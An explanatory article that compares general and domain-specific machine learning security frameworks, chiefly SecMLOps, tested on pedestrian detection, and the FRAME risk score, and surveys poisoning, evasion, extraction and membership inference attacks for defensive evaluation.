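# General and Domain-Specific Security Frameworks for Machine Learning: Medical Imaging, Fraud Detection and Autonomous Driving Compared

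## What a machine learning security framework contains

A machine learning security framework is a set of steps, controls or rules for protecting machine learning systems against deliberate attack. These systems learn their behaviour from examples. Engineers give a model thousands of labelled scans, payments or street photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its answers match the labels. The trained model then labels new cases. Such a system still needs ordinary software security, because attackers can steal passwords or break into servers. Because the model is built from data, an attacker can also tamper with the training examples, craft inputs that mislead the trained model, or learn secrets from its answers, often without breaking into anything.

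Hospitals, banks and carmakers all use machine learning models, and their attackers have different goals. Researchers, regulators and industry bodies disagree about whether one general framework, written for machine learning in any field, can serve all three. The alternative is a domain-specific framework, whose threats, controls, thresholds or evidence are specific to one field, such as medical imaging.

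Much of the shared language for machine learning security comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. Models that read scans, flag payments or spot pedestrians are predictive.

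### Four kinds of attack

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that it would let their later, malicious messages through. The filter kept learning from incoming mail, and in every real-world poisoning case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attackers relied on this kind of continuous updating. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that is harder to notice. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a false label, and the trained model then gives that label to any image with the patch.

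Evasion attacks a trained model through its inputs, without changing the training data. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier misread real signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Most academic evasion attacks use optimisation to find the smallest change that works, but criminals may not. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

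Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by querying it many times. Suppose a company sells an online service that reads chest X-rays. A rival could submit thousands of images, record the answers and train its own model on the pairs. The copy would not be exact, but it could perform about as well on the same task, without the rival paying to label the images.

Membership inference is an attack that works out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record is in the set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because a model tends to make smaller errors on the examples it was trained on. The simplest version measures the model's error on a record and classifies the record as a member if the error falls below a fixed threshold, such as the average error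 on training examples.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long sorted attacks by the property each one breaks. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that the system does its intended job without manipulation, and availability means that legitimate users can get service when they need it. The stickers on the road sign break integrity. Membership inference breaks confidentiality by exposing facts about people in the data, and model extraction breaks it by exposing the model itself.

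Poisoning can break either integrity or availability. A backdoor breaks integrity by corrupting the answers for chosen inputs while leaving the rest unchanged. In an early attack on availability, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that it was nearly useless. Attackers can also reduce availability without access to the training data, by sending inputs that take an unusual amount of computing time or energy to process.

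Vassilev and colleagues call the first property "privacy", although the usual term in the rest of computer security is "confidentiality". They do so because researchers in machine learning security have tended to use "privacy" for leaks about either the model or its training data.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. For example, a former employee who left a bank with a copy of its fraud model could calculate which change to a payment would lower its risk score the most. A black-box attacker can only observe outputs, such as a thief who tries small purchases on a stolen card and notes which ones the bank declines. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know how the bank turns raw transactions into model inputs but have never seen the model.

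Black-box attacks are more practical than white-box attacks, and recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers still use white-box attacks to see how a system performs in the worst case. An attacker with query access can also train a substitute model and design a white-box attack against it, and this attack often works on the real target. Extraction is therefore frequently a step towards evasion.

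A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change.

### The perturbation budget and adversarial training

Evasion is trivial if the attacker may change anything. Someone who swaps a stop sign for a speed-limit sign has not fooled a classifier that classifies the new sign correctly. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written as epsilon (ε), which is the largest change to an input that they assume an attacker will make. The limit often applies to each number in the input separately. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of models that process financial data drawn as images, uses pixel values between 0 and 1 and budgets of up to 1/255, which is one step on a standard scale of 256 brightness levels.

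The budget is also an ingredient of the best-known defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. At each round the engineers' software attacks the current model, attaches the correct labels to the altered inputs, and trains on them. In its standard form the whole procedure fits in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\; \max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

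Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, and *f* the model with weights θ. The symbol δ is the change that the attacker adds, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget, which allows each number in the input to change by at most ε. The attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the loss the most, and training adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average (the 𝔼) over the training examples.

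Developers have to choose ε before training starts. A model trained against tiny changes to pixels may still fail against larger ones or against a sticker, while training against large changes usually leads to more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The repeated attacks also make training require a lot of computation.

Differential privacy also uses the letter ε, but with an unrelated meaning. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a model's outputs can reveal about any one training record, and ε is its privacy budget. A smaller ε means stronger protection; the 2020 US census release used 19.61. Differential privacy limits membership inference by design, but it gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the data and not the model.

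### Four layers of a framework

A framework can specify a vocabulary, a process, controls, and numerical thresholds together with the required evidence. Many published frameworks cover only some of these.

NIST's taxonomy is mostly vocabulary. It gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, NISTAML.031 for model extraction and NISTAML.033 for membership inference. In a presentation of the 2025 edition, Vassilev said that the index was created, among other reasons, so that people can refer precisely to an attack and its mitigations and companies can build tools to check compliance. The March 2025 edition is still current, but since June 2025 its page on NIST's website has noted an error on the first page of the index, which is to be corrected in a later revision. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary. It also describes defences and their weaknesses, but its authors do not recommend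 how much risk to accept because they consider that dependent on the application.

Process covers who does what, and when. A data engineer might have to record where each batch of training data came from, a tester might have to attack the model before release, and an operations team might have to monitor its outputs afterwards. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework of this sort, built around the cycle of developing and running a model.

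A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Examples include adversarial training, a cap on the number of queries per customer, and a rule about who may edit training data. Controls are specific to particular attacks. A query cap slows down model extraction, although an attacker with enough accounts may get round it, and it does not protect against a sticker placed on a road sign to make a model misread it.

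Thresholds are the pass marks, such as a minimum accuracy under attack at a stated ε. They mean little without rules on evidence, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. One team broke 13 such defences by tailoring attacks to each. A certificate that a model "resists evasion" is useful only if it specifies the attack, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, and the accompanying draft standard must also address thresholds and evidence.

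A security framework can be general at one layer and domain-specific at another. A bank and a carmaker can both use the word "evasion" and require an attack test before release, yet need quite different numbers in the test. Zhang and colleagues describe the structure of their process as independent of any domain, but warn that their training budget of 0.02, tuned for pedestrian detection, could be counterproductive elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) uses a budget of 0.05. Its threat model also treats some entries, such as date of birth and account age, as impossible for the attacker to change, whereas any pixel in a photograph can be changed.

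Even vocabulary can be hard to share between sectors. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a US advisory body whose cybersecurity group has more than 480 healthcare organisations as members. It wrote its own AI glossary because clinicians, compliance staff and engineers lacked common terms suited to their sector. It was concerned that a hospital and a supplier could sign a contract while meaning different things by the same word.

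### Three positions on general and specific frameworks

Some researchers hold that one general scheme is enough, at least for assessing risk. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) object in *FRAME* that earlier assessments for single fields, such as mobile networks or connected devices, gave tailored insight that did not carry over to other systems. Their method is meant for any machine learning system. It accounts for differences between fields through a questionnaire, in which the owner describes the system, the likely attacker and the harm a breach would do. It then returns a ranked list of risks, so a hospital and a bank would use the same method but get different rankings.

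The opposite view, that each field needs its own rules, has strong support among makers of medical devices. *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from the German medical technology association BVMed, calls for a "sector-first" regime in which the EU's Medical Devices Regulation remains the main law and adds only the AI requirements it does not already cover. BVMed represents companies that would have to pay to comply twice, and its paper covers AI rules in general, not just security. Writing for the trade body MedTech Europe, Olbrechts (2026) takes a milder position in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. He would keep the AI Act's requirements but have the existing device assessors check them, arguing that the risk to a patient cannot be separated from the device. A technical argument for specific rules comes from fraud detection. According to *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark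 for attacks on fraud models, the assumptions behind image tests do not transfer directly to payments, where a bank can often reject an impossible record before it reaches the model.

A middle position is to keep a general framework and derive adapted versions from it, as NIST does. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), describes a plan to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls through overlays, which are published selections and adjustments of controls for one kind of system or use. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 similarly adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the draft keeps the Framework's six functions, from "govern" to "recover", and adds considerations for AI and a priority from 1 to 3 for each item. Both NIST projects adapt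 general security rules to AI as a technology, while the EU has applied the idea to a sector. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that the amended AI Act limits certain requirements for medical devices where device law already protects people equally well or better, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements.

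## SecMLOps: a general process tested on pedestrian detection

SecMLOps, short for secure machine learning operations, is a process for any organisation that builds and runs machine learning models. It extends MLOps, the routine in which engineers train, release, monitor and retrain a model. Zhang and colleagues add security tasks to every step. Carleton University's *New Publication* (2026) announced that the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* had published their framework. They also tried part of it in one field, detecting pedestrians with a car's camera, and their measurements give some indication of which parts of a general framework depend on the field.

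### Roles and stages

The framework has five parts: people, technology, processes, governance and compliance. The first three come from an older scheme for managing IT projects. Governance and compliance cover outside rules, such as the EU's data protection law, and the internal policies and audits an organisation uses to follow them. Technology means tools for encryption, security scanning and monitoring. Under processes, engineers record where each dataset and model came from so that investigators can trace a tampered file. They also build security checks into the software that releases new versions.

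Under People, SecMLOps defines eight roles. A business stakeholder sets the security strategy, and a solution architect designs the system. A data scientist trains the model, a data engineer manages the data, a software engineer writes the surrounding code, and a DevOps engineer automates testing and release. An MLOps engineer coordinates these four. The SecMLOps engineer tests the system's security, monitors it in use, and leads incident response. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small team would have to merge some of these roles, which weakens the separation of duties.

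The process has four stages. In research and planning, the team lists what it has to protect, analyses the threats and turns them into goals, requirements, controls and policies. The main concern at this stage is a poisoned dataset or an untrustworthy pretrained model. In design, the architect chooses a model, data sources and technology that fit the policies.

In development, the engineers prepare the data and train the model. They restrict access because someone who can query the model during validation might extract it or run membership inference. In deployment, they test the model against adversarial examples before release and monitor it afterwards for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate. An attacker can cause drift deliberately and slowly, so the engineers check new data for poisoning before retraining on it and keep old versions of the model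 to fall back on.

### From a threat to a control

For the threat analysis, Zhang and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat to software systems. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it at Microsoft, according to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for a newer method of threat modelling. Each letter stands for one kind of threat, and each kind breaks one property that a secure system should have. The meanings below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the properties *TRACE*, and the examples the pedestrian detection case.

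| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | Authentication | An attacker passes off altered images as genuine camera images |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | An attacker alters a pretrained model before the team adopts it |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | Someone changes the detection algorithm and no log records it |
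| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Confidentiality | Leaked details of the model help an attacker to copy it |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | An attacker blocks the flow of camera images |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | Authorisation | An intruder takes over a process and changes its settings |

The team first draws a data-flow diagram, which maps the system's outside sources, processing steps, data stores and the flows between them. It then checks whether any of the six threats applies to each element. The diagram for the pedestrian detector has 16 elements, which makes 96 combinations of element and threat. The team gave each combination a likelihood and a colour for the severity of the harm. Only six received a "high" likelihood. Five of them concern the source of the raw images or the flow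 that carries them into the system, and the sixth is denial of service against the last processing step.

The team then links the threats to the framework's six goals: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authentication, authorisation and accountability. For each goal the team writes requirements, and for each requirement it picks controls. For example, the high risk that an attacker will feed the detector altered images falls under integrity, which leads to a requirement that the model should be harder to manipulate. In the case study, the data scientist showed that a simple attack fooled the detector, and the team chose adversarial training as the control.

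The team settled on ten controls. Eight, including encryption, access rights, backup components, multi-factor login and audit logs, would suit almost any IT system. Only adversarial training is specific to machine learning, although the tenth control, input validation, also includes a check for signs of adversarial manipulation. This favours a general framework, since a hospital or a bank could adopt most of the list unchanged.

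STRIDE has no built-in way of ranking risks, as *TRACE* notes, so the ratings in the matrix reflect the judgement of the people who assigned them. Microsoft itself warns that the checklist can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would find. The ratings also depend on the field. Membership inference comes under information disclosure, which got no rating above "medium" for the pedestrian detector. A hospital whose training data reveal diagnoses would probably rate information disclosure higher.

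### The experiment

The detector in the experiment is *VLPD* (2023), which uses a model trained on both images and text to tell pedestrians from the rest of a street scene. Zhang and colleagues trained it on CityPersons, a set of street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The dataset has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images. Zhang and colleagues say these come from 27 cities, but that count includes the cities in a separate test set. The validation images come from only three cities, according to *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017).

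The pedestrian detection test used three attacks. The first, data poisoning, alters each label with a probability of 10%. The attacker moves the labelled centre of a pedestrian onto another object, such as a tree or streetlight, so that the model learns to detect the wrong things.

The second attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an evasion attack that dates from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step:

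$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; w)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ shows, for each pixel of the image *x*, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's loss *L*. Here *y* is the correct label and *w* is the model's weights. The attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. Zhang and colleagues set ε at 0.03, which is nearly 8 of the 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

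The third attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer. It treats the boundary between two answers as if it were flat, moves the image towards it, and repeats this until the answer changes. Because the image can end up exactly on the boundary, the attacker makes the total change *r* slightly larger to push it across:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + (1+\xi)\, r$$

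The number ξ is the overshoot. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.03, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used 0.02. An overshoot of 0.03 makes the change *r* 3% larger. Unlike the perturbation budget for FGSM, it does not limit the size of *r*, which depends on the image and the model.

The defended detector used four defences against these attacks. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, along with their labels, which dilutes poisoned samples. Early stopping ends training once validation results stop improving. Adversarial training used a budget of 0.02. Model distillation transfers what a larger model has learned to a smaller one, which is supposed to be cleaner.

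The measure of success is the log-average miss rate, for which lower is better. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and engineers choose a threshold *c* below which they ignore it. A low threshold finds more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms. The miss rate at a threshold is the share of real pedestrians that the detector fails to find:

$$\text{MR}(c)=\frac{\text{FN}(c)}{\text{TP}(c)+\text{FN}(c)}, \qquad \text{laMR}=\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{9}\sum_{f\in F}\log \text{MR}(c_f)\Big)$$

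FN is the number of missed pedestrians and TP the number of detected ones. The set *F* contains nine false alarm rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image. For each rate *f*, *c<sub>f</sub>* is the threshold whose false alarm rate comes closest to *f* without exceeding it. The formula takes the geometric mean of the nine miss rates. With only two miss rates, 5% and 20%, the result would be 10%.

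Researchers usually report the measure for the "Reasonable" group, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The table also gives results for heavily hidden pedestrians, who are 25% to 65% visible.

| Attack | Reasonable, no defence | Reasonable, defended | Heavily hidden, no defence | Heavily hidden, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
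| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 49.2 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 |

Without an attack, the undefended detector missed about one pedestrian in ten in the Reasonable group. This is close to the 9.4% that *VLPD* reported, so the reproduction seems sound. FGSM raised the figure to more than one in three, and the defences reduced it to about one in seven. The defences helped against every attack, and most against the combinations.

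They also made the detector slightly worse when nobody attacked it, so that it missed 11.4% of pedestrians instead of 9.9%. It is hard to say how reliable this small difference is, because the table gives one figure for each case, with no spread over repeated training runs, and some figures look odd. For heavily hidden pedestrians, the undefended detector did better under poisoning and FGSM together (58.7) than under FGSM alone (61.4), although a second attack should not help. A separate comparison of training runs suggests a larger loss in performance, with the undefended detector settling at 11.3% and versions with adversarial training and early stopping settling at 16.35% for a budget of 0.02 and 23.65% for 0.04.

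Zhang and colleagues also compared the full set of defences with its components. At 15% poisoning, the full set had a miss rate of about 22%, against 30% for adversarial training with early stopping, 35% for CutMix and 40% for distillation. With all three attacks at full strength, its miss rate was about 40%, while the best component's exceeded 55%. However, adversarial training with early stopping, the defences that work during training, sometimes matched or beat the full set, so a team with little time could start with those two and add the others if its own tests show a benefit.

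The defences also slowed the detector from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. A car at 30 km/h travels about 7 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute 5 to 8 milliseconds to input validation. They also cite 15 to 20% longer running times for adversarially trained models, which is puzzling, because adversarial training changes a model's weights and not the number of calculations it performs. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15% more processor time. This overhead would matter more on small devices, where Zhang and colleagues expect engineers to use a lighter version of the framework.

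### What the experiment tests

The rows that Zhang and colleagues label "SecMLOps" in their results describe a detector trained with four techniques. An engineer could apply all four without a business stakeholder, a data-flow diagram or an audit. Testing the process would require comparing a team that follows it with one that does not, to see which overlooks fewer threats. The experiment supports only the controls chosen at the end of the process, and some of the techniques match those controls only loosely. Zhang and colleagues count CutMix and early stopping as forms of input validation, which is meant to detect and reject corrupted data, but neither technique rejects data.

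The attacks are also fairly weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described FGSM as a coarse approximation of the best attack in 2015, and in one of their comparisons it needed changes about five times larger than DeepFool did. The experiment's adversarial training uses a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps and adjusts the direction each time, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how the defended detector performs against it. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) tested their detectors with attacks of 40 to 100 steps. On a dataset of driving scenes, these attacks reduced an ordinary detector's score from 79.8 out of 100 to between 20.9 and 34.8.

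Repeating standard attacks is not enough either, because some defences only disturb the gradients that common attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, although a different method would still find harmful changes to the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a tester has to assume an attacker who knows the defence and designs an attack against it. Zhang and colleagues built their attacks with two public toolkits and do not describe any attack designed for their mix of defences.

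All the evasion attacks were digital, meaning the attacker edits the image after the camera has taken it. An attacker on the street would have to use stickers, patches or light instead. Adversarial training may not carry over to such attacks, because its effect depends on the examples the engineers trained on. *AdROD* (2026) tests this with patches added to images of stop signs. A detector trained on stop signs with a different kind of patch did better than one trained with both a different object and a different kind of patch.

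The digital test is still useful. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that fails against small digital changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, while a model that passes may still fail against them. The results for the undefended detector are therefore stronger evidence than those for the defended one. A carmaker can conclude that it should not release this detector without protection, but not that these four defences are sufficient.

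The framework's security policy for the detector also requires that, before release, a model keep at least "80% of baseline performance" under FGSM with ε up to 0.03 and DeepFool with ξ up to 0.03. The policy does not define performance, and whether the defended detector passes depends on the definition. If performance means 100 minus the miss rate, the undefended detector scores 90.1 without an attack. The defended one scores 85.1 under FGSM, which is 94% of that baseline, and keeps 86% under FGSM and DeepFool together. If the rule applies to the miss rate itself, so that it may grow by at most a quarter, from 9.9% to 12.4%, the same detector fails under FGSM, under DeepFool and under both together.

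The first definition is very lenient. A detector could miss almost 28% of pedestrians under attack, nearly three times the baseline of 9.9%, and still pass. The limit on ξ does not limit the size of the attack, since raising ξ from 0.03 to 0.05 makes the change to the image only about 2% larger. Zhang and colleagues say they matched the thresholds to their experimental findings, so the thresholds reflect how well their detector performed. A regulator would more likely start from the number of missed pedestrians it is willing to accept.

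The miss rate also depends on which pedestrians are counted. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) show that the Reasonable group can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car, because it relies only on the height and visibility of the boxes. They propose a separate miss rate for clearly visible people within braking distance, which they calculate as 22 metres for a car at 30 km/h. At that distance, a person is about 190 pixels tall in their images. The usual measure therefore needs adjusting before it can serve as a safety threshold, even within one field.

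### One process or several versions

Zhang and colleagues also sketch how their framework would work in healthcare, finance and language processing. Language systems would need filters for malicious prompts and harmful output. In healthcare, the threats would include poisoned data that lead to wrong diagnoses and model inversion, an attack that reconstructs training data from a model. They suggest differential privacy and federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Hospitals would also log every model decision that affects a patient's care, set access rights according to the medical hierarchy and monitor for changes in the data that could make diagnoses less accurate for some groups of patients.

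In finance, attackers would try to manipulate fraud detection or credit scoring for money. The threat analysis would concentrate on tampering and repudiation. Banks would monitor transactions in real time for unusual patterns, keep cryptographic proof of which model version made each decision, and assign different people to develop and release models. Regulators would expect banks to explain their models' decisions.

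Zhang and colleagues did not test these proposals. They give no attack results, budgets or pass marks for any of the three fields, so the proposals are plausible lists of priorities and not yet domain-specific frameworks.

Zhang and colleagues make two statements about generality that seem to conflict. When discussing other fields, they write that their framework works "without requiring domain-specific reimplementation of core security principles". In the conclusion, they call for domain-specific versions of SecMLOps instead of universal ones, because the security requirements of medical imaging differ fundamentally from those of fraud detection or autonomous navigation.

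The two are compatible if they refer to different layers, because the stages, the threat analysis and the six goals could stay the same in every field while each field chooses its own controls, settings and pass marks. This is the most natural reading, since Zhang and colleagues present SecMLOps as a way to arrive at security measures and warn against copying their numbers.

However, the evidence for the two halves is uneven. The claim that settings must vary has some support, even within pedestrian detection. The best training budget was 0.02 to 0.03 against poisoning, 0.02 to 0.035 against FGSM and 0.025 to 0.03 against DeepFool. The loss in detection performance from a defence can vary much more between datasets. Lébé and colleagues built a defence that does not depend on a particular attack, a detector whose internal layers limit how far a small change in the image can alter the output.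 On unattacked images, it scored 3 points lower than an ordinary detector on driving scenes, but 22 points lower on a general collection of photographs.

The claim that the process can stay the same across domains rests on a single application. It is also hard to disprove if any part that fails to transfer can be called a setting rather than a principle. There is reason to doubt that the threat analysis works equally well in every domain. *TRACE* describes LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE, which has seven categories where STRIDE has only one, information disclosure. LINDDUN's existence supports the view in *TRACE* that a threat model works best when its categories match the kind of risk, and a hospital might well need the longer list.

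Fraud detection raises a different difficulty because STRIDE does not cover who the attacker is or whether they had permission to act, another weakness that *TRACE* points out. A fraudster may be a real customer who logs in with the correct password and makes a payment that the bank's system allows. None of STRIDE's six categories describes that person well, so a bank would have to add to the analysis itself, not just change the numbers.

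## FRAME: one risk score for any machine learning system

FRAME, the general risk assessment by Shapira and colleagues, includes a formula for ranking risks and a description of the attacker, both of which STRIDE lacks. It is meant for people who know their own system well but have no training in adversarial attacks. They only fill in the questionnaire, and software completes the assessment.

### The questionnaire and the list of attacks

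The questionnaire has 33 questions. Eleven concern the severity of possible harms, such as wrong answers for chosen inputs, leaked training records or a slower service. Eighteen concern conditions that help or hinder an attacker, including access to the training data, checks on incoming data, and how much of the model's output the attacker can see. FRAME converts the answers to these 29 questions into numbers between 0 and 1. The last four questions cover the type of model, its task, its data and its field.

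The owner answers the questions with one particular attacker in mind. For an online shop whose model ranks product reviews, Shapira and colleagues chose a person who poses as a buyer and submits reviews. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, but each question keeps its meaning and its role in the calculation. For the shop, a general question about incorrect outputs becomes one about poor reviews at the top of the page.

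FRAME also has a list of 78 attacks, which is the same for every system. Shapira and colleagues used the literature and the help of experts to link each attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it causes. The list is long because it separates variants. Evasion, for example, has five entries, which differ in what the attacker knows about the model and can see of its output.

### From answers to feasibility

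The first calculation estimates how feasible each attack is for the chosen attacker. FRAME does this separately for digital attacks, such as an altered file sent to the model, and physical ones, such as a sticker in front of a camera:

$$F_m(a) = s_m \prod_{f \in M(a)} s_f$$

Here *a* is the attack, *m* is the route (digital or physical), and *M(a)* is the set of conditions the attack needs. Each *s<sub>f</sub>* is the score for one condition, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the score for how easily the attacker can reach the model by that route. Because the formula multiplies the scores, an attack with many conditions gets a low feasibility. If every answer were 0.8, an evasion attack with four conditions would get 0.41, and a poisoning attack with nine would get 0.13.

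FRAME then takes the logarithm, which narrows such gaps, and stretches the results to fit a scale from 0 to 1:

$$N_m(a) = \frac{\log\big(F_m(a)+\epsilon\big) - \min_m}{\max_m - \min_m}$$

The minimum and maximum come from all the attacks on the same system by the same route, so the easiest attack always gets 1 and the hardest 0. The ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, not a perturbation budget. Shapira and colleagues do not give its value, although it affects the scores. For example, if the easiest attack has a feasibility of 1, another has 0.1, and a third is impossible, the middle attack gets 0.67 with ε at 0.001 but 0.83 with ε at 0.000001. When no attack is possible by a given route, the formula divides zero by zero, which the software presumably treats as a special case.

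### Success rates from published studies

FRAME also uses a success rate, because a feasible attack can still fail. The rate comes from a dataset of published attacks. Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar for combinations of attack types and fields, including healthcare and finance, and kept papers published from 2010 onwards in a fixed list of conferences and journals. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract each attack's details, including the model, the data, the attacker's knowledge and the success rate. A paper that tests a white-box and a black-box attack on both text and images produces four records.

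If any records match both the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. If there are none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and combines the results, giving closer matches more weight:

$$SR_m(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i B_{i,m}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*B<sub>i,m</sub>* is the average success rate of the records found at step *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of that step. For example, suppose the closest available records show an average success rate of 40% and have a weight of 3, while more distant ones show 80% and have a weight of 1. The estimate is then 50%. The weights depend on how close the match is, not on the number of records, so a single study can count as much as a hundred.

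### The final score

Multiplying feasibility by the success rate gives the likelihood *L* for each route. FRAME combines the two likelihoods, multiplies the result by the impact *I*, and puts it on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$L(a) = 1 - (1-L_{\text{digital}})(1-L_{\text{physical}}), \qquad S(a) = 10 \cdot L(a) \cdot I(a)$$

A hypothetical attack has a likelihood of 0.2 by the physical route and 0.5 by the digital route. The chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the combined likelihood is 0.6. With an impact of 0.9, the score is 5.4 out of 10. This assumes that the two routes fail independently. In practice they share most of their conditions, so a system that resists one may well resist the other, and the true likelihood could be closer to 0.5.

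The impact formula contains what looks like a printing error. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms, but their formula does the opposite:

$$I_{\text{printed}}(a) = \prod_{i}\big(1-s_i\big), \qquad I_{\text{corrected}}(a) = 1-\prod_{i}\big(1-s_i\big)$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the severity of harm *i*. For one harm with a severity of 0.9, the printed version gives 0.1 and the corrected version 0.9. The published results fit the corrected version. For example, the owners of the review system considered attacks on integrity the most serious, and those attacks got the highest scores.

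Even with the corrected formula, the ranking depends partly on how finely the list divides up the harms. The list counts some poisoning attacks as causing three harms: slower answers, more expensive training, and wrong results for all users. Three moderate harms of 0.5 each combine to 0.875, which is more than one serious harm of 0.8.

Finally, two rules set the risk scores of impossible attacks to zero. An attack that relies on the model's confidence scores keeps its risk score only if, during training or use, the attacker can see those confidence scores or has full access to the model's workings. A white-box attack requires complete knowledge of the model or full access. If a bank's customers see only "approved" or "declined", and learn nothing about how the bank trains its model, all attacks that rely on confidence scores get a risk score of zero.

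### The same calculation for three systems

The table applies the formulas to a scan reader, a fraud detector and a self-driving car, using invented numbers. Each cell shows feasibility multiplied by success rate and impact, followed by the score out of 10. The success rates are fixed at 0.6 for digital evasion, 0.4 for physical evasion, and 0.5 for membership inference and poisoning. In a real assessment, they would also change with the type of model and data.

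| System and attacker | Evasion | Membership inference | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader; a company with a query account | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Fraud detector; a thief with stolen cards | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.8 |
| Car; a vandal at the roadside | 1.0 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 4.0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
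| Car; a contractor abroad who labels training images | 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 5.0 |

Membership inference ranks first for the scan reader, because the hospital rates a leak of patient data as very severe and a radiologist rechecks every scan. Evasion ranks first for the fraud detector. For the car, evasion ranks first if the attacker is a vandal, and poisoning ranks first if the attacker is a contractor. The choice of attacker can thus change the ranking as much as a change of field. FRAME leaves that choice to the owner, so an owner who has never considered the people who label the images will miss the risk they pose.

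### Comparing scores between systems

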